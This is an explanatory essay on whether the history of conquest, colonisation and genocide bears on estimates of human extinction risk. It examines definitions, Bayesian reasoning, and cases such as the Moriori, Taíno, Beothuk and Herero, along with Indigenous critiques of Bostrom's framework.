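# Conquest, colonisation and genocide as evidence about the risk of human extinction

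## What is being estimated, and how could the destruction of a group bear on it?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. It has never happened, so nobody can count past cases to estimate how often it occurs. But people have destroyed other peoples many times, through conquest, settlement and outright killing. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) recognises in its preamble that genocide has inflicted great losses on humanity "at all periods of history".

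It is not obvious whether the destruction of particular groups should change anyone's estimate of the risk to humanity as a whole. From the same history of conquest, one person might conclude that extinction is a real danger, because people plainly do destroy each other, and another that humanity will survive anything, because some people always have. To judge between them, we need to know what each means by "destroyed" and what makes a past event evidence about a future one.

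### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of a people

Because the definition above includes the phrase "leaving no descendants", it would not count as extinction if our distant descendants had evolved into another species. This is close to what the philosopher Émile Torres, in an essay for Salon (2023), calls "final extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out and no successors take its place. Torres distinguishes this from "terminal extinction", in which the species dies out forever.

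An estimate also needs a time period. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly end at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the concern is premature extinction. In practice, the number in dispute is the probability that everyone dies within a stated period, such as the next century. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across all the environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

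*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term that covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Greaves gives examples in which plenty of people stay alive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced technology never returning. Or an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the world. The difference matters here because conquest often looks more like lasting subjection than the death of everyone. Evidence that conquered peoples rarely regain their independence would therefore be relevant to existential catastrophe, but perhaps not to extinction.

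Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word *genocide*, defined it in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) as the destruction of a nation or of an ethnic group. He sorted its techniques under eight headings: political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral. His definition is narrower than everyday use suggests because it covers only these groups, and broader because it includes techniques other than killing. In a passage that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes in *Coining a Word and Championing a Cause*, he wrote that genocide does not necessarily mean the immediate destruction of a nation, except where the killers murder all its members.

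The 1948 Genocide Convention has a shorter list of acts, which count as genocide if they are committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. A genocide can leave the group in existence, because the definition includes intent to destroy only part of it. A people can also die out without genocide in the legal sense, for instance if an epidemic that nobody meant to spread kills its members.

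A count of genocides is therefore not a count of peoples that have ended. This report uses *group destruction* to mean the end of a people, either through the death of its members or through the loss of its land, language and institutions. The term still covers very different things, three of which need to be distinguished.

Physical destruction is the death of a group's members. One example is the extermination campaigns in Guatemala, which Akhavan, in *Cultural genocide* (2016), judges to fit squarely within the legal definition of genocide. The physical destruction there was partial, since Guatemala's Maya peoples survive. Cultural destruction breaks up what keeps a group going as a group, though its members may live on. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015) used the term "cultural genocide" for the policy behind the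 country's residential schools, which set out to assimilate Aboriginal children. Political destruction removes a people's power to govern itself. The same commission said that eliminating Aboriginal governments was one of the central goals of Canadian policy for over a century.

These categories can overlap. Facing History's *The Charge of Genocide* quotes Duncan Campbell Scott, a senior official in Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, conceding in 1910 that children in the schools died at much higher rates than in their villages, but adding that this alone did not justify a change of policy. His aim was assimilation, and children died as a result. The categories should still be kept separate, because only physical destruction is a smaller version of human extinction. A people that lost its government but kept its children has suffered something terrible, but of a different kind from extinction.

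### Where genocide sits in Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, places the destruction of a people and the destruction of humanity on one diagram. The diagram classifies risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly the risk would affect each member. It has three levels of scope and two of intensity, making six cells, each with an example.

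| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

Bostrom calls a disaster endurable if its victims can recover or find some way of coping, and terminal if it annihilates them or cripples them for good, leaving the kind of life they hoped for largely out of reach. Life imprisonment is terminal for a person, as death is, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a group. His main example of a local terminal risk is genocide leading to the annihilation of a people, and he notes that "this happened to several Indian nations". He reserves the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. Because genocide is classed as local, it cannot be an existential catastrophe on this scheme, however complete it is, and the critical study *Calamity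 Theory* faults the scheme for this.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) later enlarged the grid. Scope now extends to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and the worst ordinary grade of severity is "crushing". Genocide keeps the same position in the grid, as local in scope and crushing in severity.

Genocide and X are in the same column of the grid because they have the same intensity. They differ in scope, since genocide affects one people and X affects all people. Both axes measure how bad an outcome would be. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension, which he left off the figure, so the grid doesn't show whether the frequency of genocide is a guide to the chance of X. Anyone who wants to infer one from the other needs a separate argument for that link.

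### When a past event changes an estimate

To estimate how likely your boiler is to break down this winter, you could look up what happened to 100 boilers of the same make and age. In forecasting, those boilers are your *reference class*, a set of past cases taken to resemble the case you are forecasting. If ten of them broke down, the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred within the reference class, is 10 per cent.

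Then your boiler starts to bang. Suppose that 6 of the 10 boilers that failed had banged beforehand, and that 18 of the 90 sound ones banged as well. Banging is three times as common among the boilers that went on to fail (60 per cent against 20 per cent). That figure of three is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. To update, you multiply the odds by it:

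odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a breakdown were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio of 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since 24 boilers banged and 6 of them failed. If the boilers without a fault had banged as often as the faulty ones, the ratio would have been one and your estimate should have stayed at 10 per cent, however alarming the noise.

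A history of conquest should raise an estimate of extinction risk only if conquests are more probable in a world where extinction is likely than in one where it is unlikely. How dreadful the conquests were has no direct bearing on the size of the update. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the danger they have in mind is an asteroid, both should expect the same history of conquest, so the likelihood ratio is one. If the danger is that people will turn whatever weapons they have on strangers, a more dangerous world probably has more massacres in its past, and the ratio is above one, though it is hard to say by how much. The size of the update therefore depends on an explanation of why past conquest and extinction risk go together, and without that explanation there are no grounds for updating.

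Humanity's survival should be assessed in the same way. Bostrom (2002) argues that there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the impact of a species-destroying comet or asteroid. If he is right, then for nearly the whole period in which peoples were destroying one another, no conqueror could have killed everyone even by trying. Both of our forecasters would have predicted that humanity would survive those centuries, so its survival gives little support to either.

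### Frequency, mechanism and disposition

The destruction of a people could bear on the risk of human extinction in at least three ways. The historical record could provide evidence of a frequency, a mechanism or a disposition. These three arguments are easy to confuse because they draw on the same events, but a flaw that defeats one may not affect the others.

Someone who wants a frequency counts the cases and treats the result as a base rate. If this works, it yields an actual number, which the other two approaches cannot. Bostrom describes how it works for meteors, where smaller impacts help to quantify the probability of one large enough to wipe out the species. Small and large meteors arrive by the same process, so the frequency of small impacts is evidence about the frequency of large ones. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent of this kind. Counting genocides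 would help only if killing a people and killing everyone were likewise small and large versions of one process. An obvious reason to doubt this is that the people who destroyed another group survived, while human extinction would leave no survivors.

A frequency can also be estimated from humanity's long survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the track record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. He also reports a caution from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, that the figure leaves out how those natural threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom denies that such a record is any comfort about new human-made dangers, which we have "no track record of surviving". When a frequency argument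 fails, it is because its reference class doesn't match the risk being estimated, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Reading the record for a *mechanism* means asking how a stronger party overwhelms a weaker one. A single well-documented conquest can establish that a certain route to defeat is possible, including for people who thought themselves safe. It shows that if a party with similar advantages appeared and acted in a similar way, the weaker side could lose quickly. Putting a probability on that defeat also requires an estimate of how likely such a party is to appear and act that way. Mechanism arguments fail when the cause of the past defeat is missing from the new case. The standard worry is disease. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, Koch and colleagues estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. If disease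 caused most of the destruction, arguments that attribute it to the colonists' guns or cunning are wrong about the main cause.

A *disposition* is what people are willing to do to others. If people have repeatedly been willing to wipe out whole communities, we should not rely on decency as a safeguard against their using a weapon that could kill everyone. This is the most modest of the three conclusions and probably the easiest to support. Its weakness is that being willing to destroy another group is very different from being willing to destroy everyone, including oneself. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks, came closer to the latter than almost any other group, but ÓhÉigeartaigh describes its ambition as wiping out all of humanity except the cult's several thousand members. Disposition also has little bearing on accidents,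 which could cause *omnicide*, the killing of all human beings, without anyone intending it.

A recent exchange about artificial intelligence shows how easily people confuse mechanism with disposition. *defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, answers a reader who had likened critics of "fear-based" approaches to someone telling Native Americans that their fear of European settlers was the problem. The reader's point is about mechanism, namely that it is unwise to ignore the dangers of a powerful newcomer. The reply is largely about disposition. It argues that colonisers viewed Native peoples as subhuman as "a prior commitment", so no diplomacy could have changed the outcome, whereas people today are building AI themselves and can steer it. Evidence about what colonisers believed could refute that account of the conquest without weakening the reader's warning about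 powerful newcomers.

The main objection to using the record at all is that the people who destroyed these groups regarded them as non-human. On this view, the groups' destruction is evidence about how people treat those they consider non-human, but not about the danger to humanity itself.

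## What happened to the peoples said to have been destroyed?

That objection and the argument it answers both assume that conquerors destroyed the groups in question. Sometimes they did, but people use "destroyed" for everything from groups with no known survivors to groups with millions of living descendants. Six cases show this range: the Taíno of Hispaniola, the Nahua and their neighbours in central Mexico, the Beothuk of Newfoundland, Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, and the Herero and Nama of what is now Namibia. In all six the population collapsed. Popular accounts have declared four of these peoples extinct, three of them wrongly.

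### How many people did the Americas lose?

The largest collapse followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas in 1492. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, estimate that 60.5 million indigenous people lived there in that year. The 90 per cent loss mentioned earlier is their estimate for the century that followed. They estimated the loss to test whether forest growing back over abandoned farmland could explain a dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide around 1600.

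They collected 119 published estimates and sorted them into seven regions, without judging which were better. They then combined the estimates in every possible way, pairing each low figure for Mexico with each high figure for Amazonia, for example, and added up each combination to get about 2 × 10^28 totals. The median total is 60.5 million, and half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. A second method, which draws combinations at random, gave 64.1 million.

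For the population after the epidemics they found only seven regional estimates, too few to repeat the exercise. So they took the median of the published totals for 1600, which is six million, and subtracted:

60.5 million − 6 million = 54.5 million, or 90 per cent of the starting population

Koch and colleagues' range of 87 to 92 per cent is narrower than it should be, because it varies the starting population but holds the final one at six million. Published figures for the survivors, at dates between 1600 and 1700, run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. With 14.4 million survivors, the loss from 60.5 million would be 76 per cent. The 54.5 million is also a fall in population, though Koch and colleagues describe it as people who died. Nearly everyone alive at the start would have died within a century anyway, and part of the shortfall is missing births.

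The estimated loss depends even more on the starting figure. Koch and colleagues recalculated the loss using other scholars' starting figures, assuming that six million people were left in 1600. It is 29 per cent with Alfred Kroeber's low estimate from 1939 and 94 per cent with Henry Dobyns's high one.

Estimates differ this much because nobody counted the population before contact. Epidemics often arrived before explorers did, and colonial censuses began only decades after contact. Scholars therefore work backwards from the sizes of armies, baptism records, tribute payments, the remains of houses, or the extent of soils that people had enriched by farming. Turning any of these into a population requires assumptions. For tribute, these include how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and how many were exempt. Some early scholars accepted the first censuses as a fair guide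 to the population before contact, which leaves out most of the losses. Dobyns, by contrast, applied the rate of loss in the Valley of Mexico to all of central Mexico, and so estimated that as many as 52 million people had lived there before contact.

Anyone who estimates an earlier population by projecting back from a later census has to assume a rate of loss. Calculating the rate of loss from that estimate would be circular, because it would just return the assumed rate.

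### Hispaniola and central Mexico

Scholars working from the same eyewitness report have estimated that between 60,000 and 8 million people lived on Hispaniola, the island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, before the Spanish conquest. The report, by the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas, gave a figure of 4 million. Most estimates for the whole Caribbean are far lower, between 300,000 and 500,000. The first census of Hispaniola, in 1508, counted 60,000 indigenous people. Koch and colleagues call this a fall of 85 per cent from Las Casas's figure, which must be a slip, because a fall from 4 million would be 98.5 per cent and a fall from 400,000 would be 85 per cent. In the 1540s a Spanish chronicler doubted that 500 indigenous people remained on Hispaniola, and by 1570 about 22,000 remained in the whole Caribbean.

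Disease can't be the whole explanation on Hispaniola. Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak there to 1497, but smallpox, the worst of the new diseases, reached the island only at the end of 1518, ten years after the census. By then the Spaniards had put much of the population to work in gold mines and on estates, and fields had gone unplanted. They had also massacred chiefs and their followers to break resistance. The Spaniards wanted the Taíno for their labour, but that didn't save them. As the workers died, the Spaniards raided the Bahamas for more captives, which makes little sense as part of a plan to empty the islands.

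In central Mexico, which Hernán Cortés invaded in 1519, epidemics played a much larger part. Estimates of the population before the invasion range from 2.2 million to Dobyns's 52 million, and many scholars settle near 20 million for Mexico as a whole. Smallpox killed 30 to 50 per cent of Mexico's people in 1520. Between 1545 and 1548, an epidemic that the Nahua called *cocoliztli* killed perhaps 80 per cent of those it reached. Scholars still dispute its cause. The first full census, in 1568, recorded 2.7 million people in central Mexico. The population reached its lowest point, 1.5 million, in 1650, which is a loss of 93 per cent in 130 years if it started at 20 million.

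Cortés's forces and their local allies killed great numbers of people in the siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. But the Spanish Crown lived off the tribute and labour of its new subjects, so it had no reason to want them dead. The Aztec empire ended in 1521, but its people survived, and more than 1.5 million Mexicans speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, today.

### How conquest made disease deadlier

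Losses of 90 per cent are much larger than those single epidemics usually cause. The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europeans, and smallpox killed 20 to 25 per cent of Icelanders between 1707 and 1709. Koch and colleagues attribute the higher losses in the Americas to repeated epidemics of different diseases. People who survived influenza could still die of smallpox or measles. They list at least eight major diseases. If eight epidemics each killed 30 per cent of those still alive, a death rate no worse than in many other epidemics in history, the total loss would be about 94 per cent (1 − 0.7⁸).

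This arithmetic assumes that the population never recovers between epidemics. Normally it would recover at least partly, since survivors acquire immunity and have children. One explanation for the long decline is the conquest itself. The other is that a small group settled the Americas, so their descendants had less varied genetic defences against infection. Koch and colleagues report that no evidence links this lack of variety to the severity of the epidemics.

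Colonists forced people to move, often into crowded settlements, and took the healthy ones away to work. When most of a village fell ill at once, nobody could bring in the harvest or nurse the sick, so people who might have recovered died of hunger or neglect. Others fled along the trade routes and carried the infection with them. Births fell. Europeans after the Black Death still had their land and their own labour, and their numbers eventually came back. The colonists left the peoples of the Americas much less to recover with.

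The deaths can't be divided neatly between disease, forced labour, famine and killing. If a man died of measles in a mining camp, underfed and far from anyone who would look after him, then disease, forced labour and hunger all contributed to his death. Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics and say that war, slavery and hunger added to them, but they don't give a percentage for each cause, and I doubt anyone could.

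### Newfoundland and Tasmania

The Beothuk of Newfoundland came closest to disappearing altogether. Most estimates put their population at between 500 and 1,000 when Europeans began to settle the island in the early 1600s, though some are higher. English settlers took over the bays and river mouths where the Beothuk had caught salmon and seals, and the Beothuk retreated inland, where there was too little to eat. Tuberculosis killed many of them, and settlers and trappers shot an unknown number of others. The colony's governors forbade these killings from 1769 and offered rewards for friendly contact, which encouraged kidnapping. In 1819, for example, colonists seized a woman named Demasduit and killed her husband when he tried to free her. Her niece Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists, died of tuberculosis in St John's in 1829.

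No Beothuk community exists today, but some people may have Beothuk ancestors. Mi'kmaq oral tradition includes marriages with Beothuk, and geneticists have found that a few living people have maternal lineages close to those of Beothuk remains. However, a shared lineage could go back to a common ancestor long before 1829.

In Tasmania, killing played a much larger part. When the British arrived in 1803, the island had between 3,000 and 15,000 Aboriginal inhabitants, with most estimates in the lower half of that range. In the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, colonists killed many hundreds of Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent about 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but they captured only two.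 His agents then persuaded some 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, where most of them died of disease. By 1847 the government had 47 people left in its care.

Some colonists openly called for extermination, but Arthur's stated aim was removal, and historians still disagree about whether what happened amounts to genocide. Lemkin thought it did, and wrote about Tasmania in notes he never published. When Truganini, one of the 47, died in 1876, newspapers announced the end of her people. They overlooked the families of the Bass Strait islands, where Aboriginal women, many of them abducted, had had children with European seal hunters.

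### The Moriori

The Moriori are a Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, about 860 kilometres east of New Zealand. They call the main island Rēkohu. According to the historical account in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, they numbered at least 2,000 before Europeans first arrived in 1791, and had outlawed warfare and killing. In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed there on a British ship. They had heard that the islands were attractive and that the inhabitants would put up little resistance.

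The Moriori fed the newcomers and, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, nursed them back to health after the voyage. When the newcomers turned hostile, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that their law of peace was a covenant with their gods, and the council decided not to fight. The invaders attacked the Moriori when they went home, and enslaved those they did not kill.

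For this case there is something that the others lack, a list of the victims by name. In 1862 the surviving elders compiled a petition to the governor, George Grey, recording who had been alive in 1835 and what had become of them. The Hokotehi Moriori Trust's *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) gives the totals:

- 226 people whom the invaders killed directly (108 women and 118 men)
- 1,336 who died in slavery, from abuse or from *kongenge*, a deep despair
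- 101 survivors

These add up to 1,663, though the elders left out many children whose names they could not remember. About 14 per cent of the people on the list were killed, rather than the "one fifth" that the trust mentions. Māori accounts give a higher number of killings, around 300, or about a sixth of the population. The NZ Herald says that 1,366 people died of despair, but this is probably a misprint, since the list would not add up with that figure.

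On either count, most of the deaths came afterwards. The Waitangi Tribunal investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori. According to the NZ Herald, it found that the captors housed Moriori badly, subjected them to "extreme labour" and for a time killed them at whim. The captors also forbade Moriori to marry or have children. According to Te Ara, many also died of diseases that Europeans had introduced. The elders' list has no separate heading for disease, so those deaths are presumably among the 1,336.

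The evidence of intent is mixed. The invaders came for land and kept the inhabitants as labour, which suggests conquest rather than planned extermination. But a ban on having children would end any people within a lifetime, whatever the ban's purpose, and under the Genocide Convention preventing births is an act of genocide if the intent is to destroy the group.

An outside authority ended the slavery. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but a magistrate announced the end of slavery only in 1863. Most of the Māori settlers had returned to the mainland by 1868. In 1870 the Native Land Court nevertheless awarded them more than 97 per cent of the land, on the grounds that they had conquered it. Many Moriori then left, and by 1901 only 31 lived on Rēkohu.

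### The Herero and Nama

The Herero rose against German colonial rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, in January 1904. After defeating them that August, the German commander, Lothar von Trotha, drove them into the Omaheke desert and posted soldiers to keep them from the waterholes. On 2 October he issued a written order declaring that his troops would shoot every Herero within German borders, armed or unarmed, and would no longer take in women and children. Thirst and hunger probably killed more people in the desert than bullets did.

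The German government made Trotha withdraw the order in December. The army then put the survivors in camps, along with the Nama, who had gone to war with the Germans that October. Prisoners did forced labour, and many died of exhaustion, malnutrition and disease. Before the war there were perhaps 80,000 Herero and 20,000 Nama. A German count in 1911 found about 15,000 Herero and just under 10,000 Nama, which would mean losses of roughly 80 and 50 per cent, although the pre-war figures are guesses. In 2021 the German government acknowledged the killings as genocide. Both peoples live in Namibia today, and the Herero alone number well over 100,000.

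| Case | Population before | Lowest known | Period | Causes of death | Evidence of intent | Descendants today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno of Hispaniola | 60,000 to 8 million | Perhaps under 500 | 1492–1540s | Forced labour, hunger, killing, disease | Massacres to break resistance; Spaniards wanted labour | Yes, of mixed ancestry |
| Central Mexico | 2.2 to 52 million | 1.5 million | 1519–1650 | Mostly epidemics, made worse by conquest | Killing in war; the Crown wanted tribute | Yes, millions |
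| Beothuk | About 500 to 1,000 | None known | Early 1600s–1829 | Hunger, tuberculosis, killing | Settlers killed; governors forbade it | No community; descent uncertain |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 3,000 to 15,000 | 47 in government care, plus island families | 1803–1847 | Killing, disease | Some colonists urged extermination; official aim was removal | Yes, thousands |
| Moriori | 1,663 named; at least 2,000 before contact | About 100 | 1835–1870 | Abuse and despair in slavery, disease, killing | Conquest and slavery, with a ban on children | Yes, about 2,000 registered |
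| Herero and Nama | About 80,000 and 20,000 | About 15,000 and 10,000 | 1904–1911 | Thirst, hunger, killing, camps | Written order against the Herero | Yes, both peoples |

Losses were not greatest where the intent to destroy a people was clearest. Trotha ordered the killing of all the Herero, and about a fifth survived. The Spanish Crown wanted its Mexican subjects alive, yet by most estimates their population had fallen by more than nine-tenths by 1650. This is partly because Trotha's order stood for only two months, while the epidemics in Mexico went on for more than a century.

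### "They did not survive"

Writers on human extinction sometimes use these peoples as a warning. The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *5 reasons why we need to start talking about existential risks* opens with the Moriori. The article says, "Unfortunately, they did not survive," but three sentences later it mentions descendants who are trying to revive the culture.

A sentence about the last "full-blooded" Moriori, who died in 1933, connects the two statements. This man, Tommy Solomon, had children, but many people at the time took his death for the end of the Moriori. If a people ended whenever all its members had some other ancestry, hardly any nation would still exist. The New Zealand Parliament more sensibly defines a Moriori as anyone descended from a Moriori ancestor, by birth or adoption.

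The same article also claims that more than 99.9 per cent of all human cultures are extinct, because they "wiped each other out, or coalesced into larger formations". But a culture that merges into a larger one may leave as many descendants as any other, so even if the percentage is right, it is almost no evidence of how often whole peoples have died.

The claim that the Moriori were extinct itself did harm. Early twentieth-century ethnographers portrayed them as an inferior race that had died out, and the *School Journal*, a government publication, taught this to New Zealand children in 1916 and 1946. The Crown has since apologised for its part in spreading the story. In the New Zealand Government's *Moriori Deed of Settlement*, the Moriori say that some of their ancestors hid their identity because of the stigma, and that many descendants grew up as Māori. A false report of extinction can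 therefore reduce the number of people willing to contradict it.

The Hokotehi Moriori Trust has 872 adults and 860 children registered, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles treaty settlements. The settlement deed puts the membership at about 2,000 and growing. According to the trust's *Our Story*, it works from a meeting house on Rēkohu, and most of its trustees represent members on the New Zealand mainland. It also owns farmland on the island. In the deed, the Moriori reject the label "conquered people", saying they kept their law of peace and never gave up their ancestral claim to the islands.

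The Moriori language has fared worse, and by 1900 nobody used it in daily life. The Spinoff's *The first ever Moriori Language Week is here* (November 2025) reports that at most about ten people can hold a conversation in it. The trust organised the week to increase that number. Its secretary, Hana-Maraea Solomon, told RNZ in *First-ever Moriori language week a 'long time coming'* (2025) that speaking the language felt like a connection to her ancestors.

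Aboriginal Tasmanians have had to fight the same claim. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, including some whose families came from the mainland. The state's parliament began returning land to the Aboriginal community in 1995. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a community organisation, teaches *palawa kani*, a language it has pieced together from surviving word lists and recordings of the island's original languages.

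Whether the Taíno died out is harder to settle. Organisations such as the United Confederation of Taíno People maintain that they never did, and genetic studies support their claim to descent. About 60 per cent of Puerto Ricans carry a maternal lineage of indigenous American origin, and DNA from a woman who lived in the Bahamas about a thousand years ago closely matches the indigenous part of Puerto Ricans' ancestry. Indigenous ancestry is lower in the Dominican Republic, on Hispaniola itself. This is good evidence that Taíno women had children who survived. Many historians doubt that a Taíno community continued without a break, and genetic studies can't settle that question because it depends on what people remembered and passed down.

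### Who survived, and what they lost

Five of the six peoples had survivors, though sometimes very few. About 6 per cent of the Moriori on the elders' list, for example, were alive in 1862. The sixth people, the Beothuk, were among the smallest and may have died out without descendants, but this is not certain.

This is weak evidence that complete destruction is rare. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, and a small people whose last members died before anyone wrote about them would not appear on any list. The reasons for survival also don't apply well to humanity as a whole, because they all depend on somebody outside the group being alive and having a reason to spare it. Conquerors spared people because they wanted workers, or had children with the women they had taken. Authorities further away called a halt, as Berlin did in 1904 and the magistrate did on Rēkohu.

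The survivors kept their land, languages and institutions to very different degrees. The Nahua lost their empire and most of their population, but kept their language and many of their villages. Germany took the Herero's land and cattle by decree, but the Herero still speak their language and have their own chiefs. None of the original Aboriginal Tasmanian languages survived as a living language. The Moriori lost nearly all their land, and the last elders who knew their language and traditions at first hand died around 1900.

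## Have some peoples already lived through an existential catastrophe?

Several Indigenous scholars describe losses on this scale as the end of a world. If they are right, existential catastrophe is not unprecedented, because some peoples have already been through one and their descendants live in its aftermath. Writers on existential risk usually reply that no existential catastrophe has ever happened. The two sides largely agree about the history but disagree about who or what must be destroyed for a catastrophe to count as existential.

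### Living after the end

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, objects to describing climate change as a dystopia still to come. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte (2018) lists the hardships that many non-Indigenous people dread most: collapsing ecosystems, lost species, economic crashes, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures. He points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured all of these under colonialism. He credits the organiser Lee Sprague with the idea that Indigenous people now live in what their ancestors would have understood as a dystopian future.

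Whyte's main example is the Anishinaabe, a group of peoples from around the Great Lakes that includes the Potawatomi. Different institutions held authority in different seasons, and the Anishinaabe made alliances by forming ties of kinship. American settlers claimed title to the land, tried to end this seasonal system of government and dismissed the leadership of women. Some communities ended up in Kansas or Oklahoma, and others found refuge in Canada. Whyte admits that he is speculating about what his ancestors would have thought, but he expects they would have seen a people with "dramatically curtailed collective agency".

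That phrase is close to Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Whyte describes one people experiencing much of what Bostrom fears for humanity. Whyte would probably dispute the word "permanently", since he writes about communities that are working to regain their agency.

Kim TallBear, a Dakota scholar at the University of Alberta, dates her people's apocalypse to 1862, when the Dakota went to war with settlers in Minnesota. They lost much of their population and land through starvation, executions, imprisonment and resettlement. In *Indigenous Genocide and Reanimation, Settler Apocalypse and Hope*, TallBear (2023) counts the Dakota alive today as the eighth generation since then. She also explains how a people can be destroyed even if some of its members survive. The techniques listed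 in the Genocide Convention target groups, and the settler society may then absorb the surviving individuals. She quotes a nineteenth-century slogan for this policy, "Kill the Indian and Save the Man".

TallBear is less distressed than most people by the thought that the present order might end. Floods in the late 1990s turned farmland near her home in South Dakota back into wetland, and she finds the abandoned farms beautiful. A friend has called her attitude "hostile joy". She doesn't deny that Indigenous communities will suffer as well. But her joy depends on someone being left to see the prairie return. She imagines the Dakota outliving the present social order, whereas human extinction would kill them too.

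The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro offer a more general account in *The Ends of the World*. Peterson (2018) explains in a review, *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, that they think anyone who talks about the end of the world has some "we" in mind, the people "whose world the world is". On this view, there are many worlds, which can end at different times and on different scales. The book includes several South American Indigenous accounts in which a world ended before our own history began. In a later essay, *The Past Is Yet to Come* (2020), they remark that when the French poet Paul Valéry lamented in 1919 that civilisations were mortal, he used the plural but meant only modern Europe.

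The book excerpt *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015) distinguishes a "world without us", in which the human species has gone and the world carries on, from "us without world", in which some form of humanity persists after its world has ended. Extinction would leave a world without us, whereas Whyte and TallBear describe something much closer to us without world.

### The case against Bostrom's threshold

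In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods challenge Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which requires a catastrophe to be both global and terminal. No event in recorded history has been both, not even the world wars, the Black Death or the enslavement of much of the world. If humanity did die out, nobody would be left to confirm that the threshold had been met. Schuster and Woods conclude that Bostrom's definition is too strict to be useful, and that he ignores people whose existence as a group was at stake.

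The threshold can be reasonable even though nothing has ever met it. Engineers who design a dam need a term for a flood higher than any on record, and nobody takes the term as an insult to the victims of earlier floods. But with no past cases to learn from, whoever draws up the list of existential risks has to rely heavily on judgement.

Schuster and Woods then argue that genocide would qualify as an existential catastrophe even under Bostrom's own definition. They write that people who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently, by removing some ways of being human and imposing new ones. They draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. Such a permanent change would limit humanity's potential, which the second half of Bostrom's definition covers.

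This fits Nazi Germany, whose leaders wanted a new racial order across a continent, better than most of the cases in the previous section. Trotha wanted the Herero out of German territory. The invaders of Rēkohu wanted land and labour, and there is no sign that they had plans for humanity in general. If a genocidal regime took over the whole world and could never be overthrown, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe, but no genocidal regime has done this.

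A better version of the argument is that when a people ends, humanity permanently loses a way of living. Whether that loss is drastic enough to meet Bostrom's definition depends on what we think humanity's potential consists of.

Schuster and Woods also accuse existential risk scholars of overlooking a huge body of relevant research on genocide. In 2013 Bostrom complained that Scopus, a database of academic papers, contained 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They see no evidence that Bostrom has read Indigenous responses to genocide.

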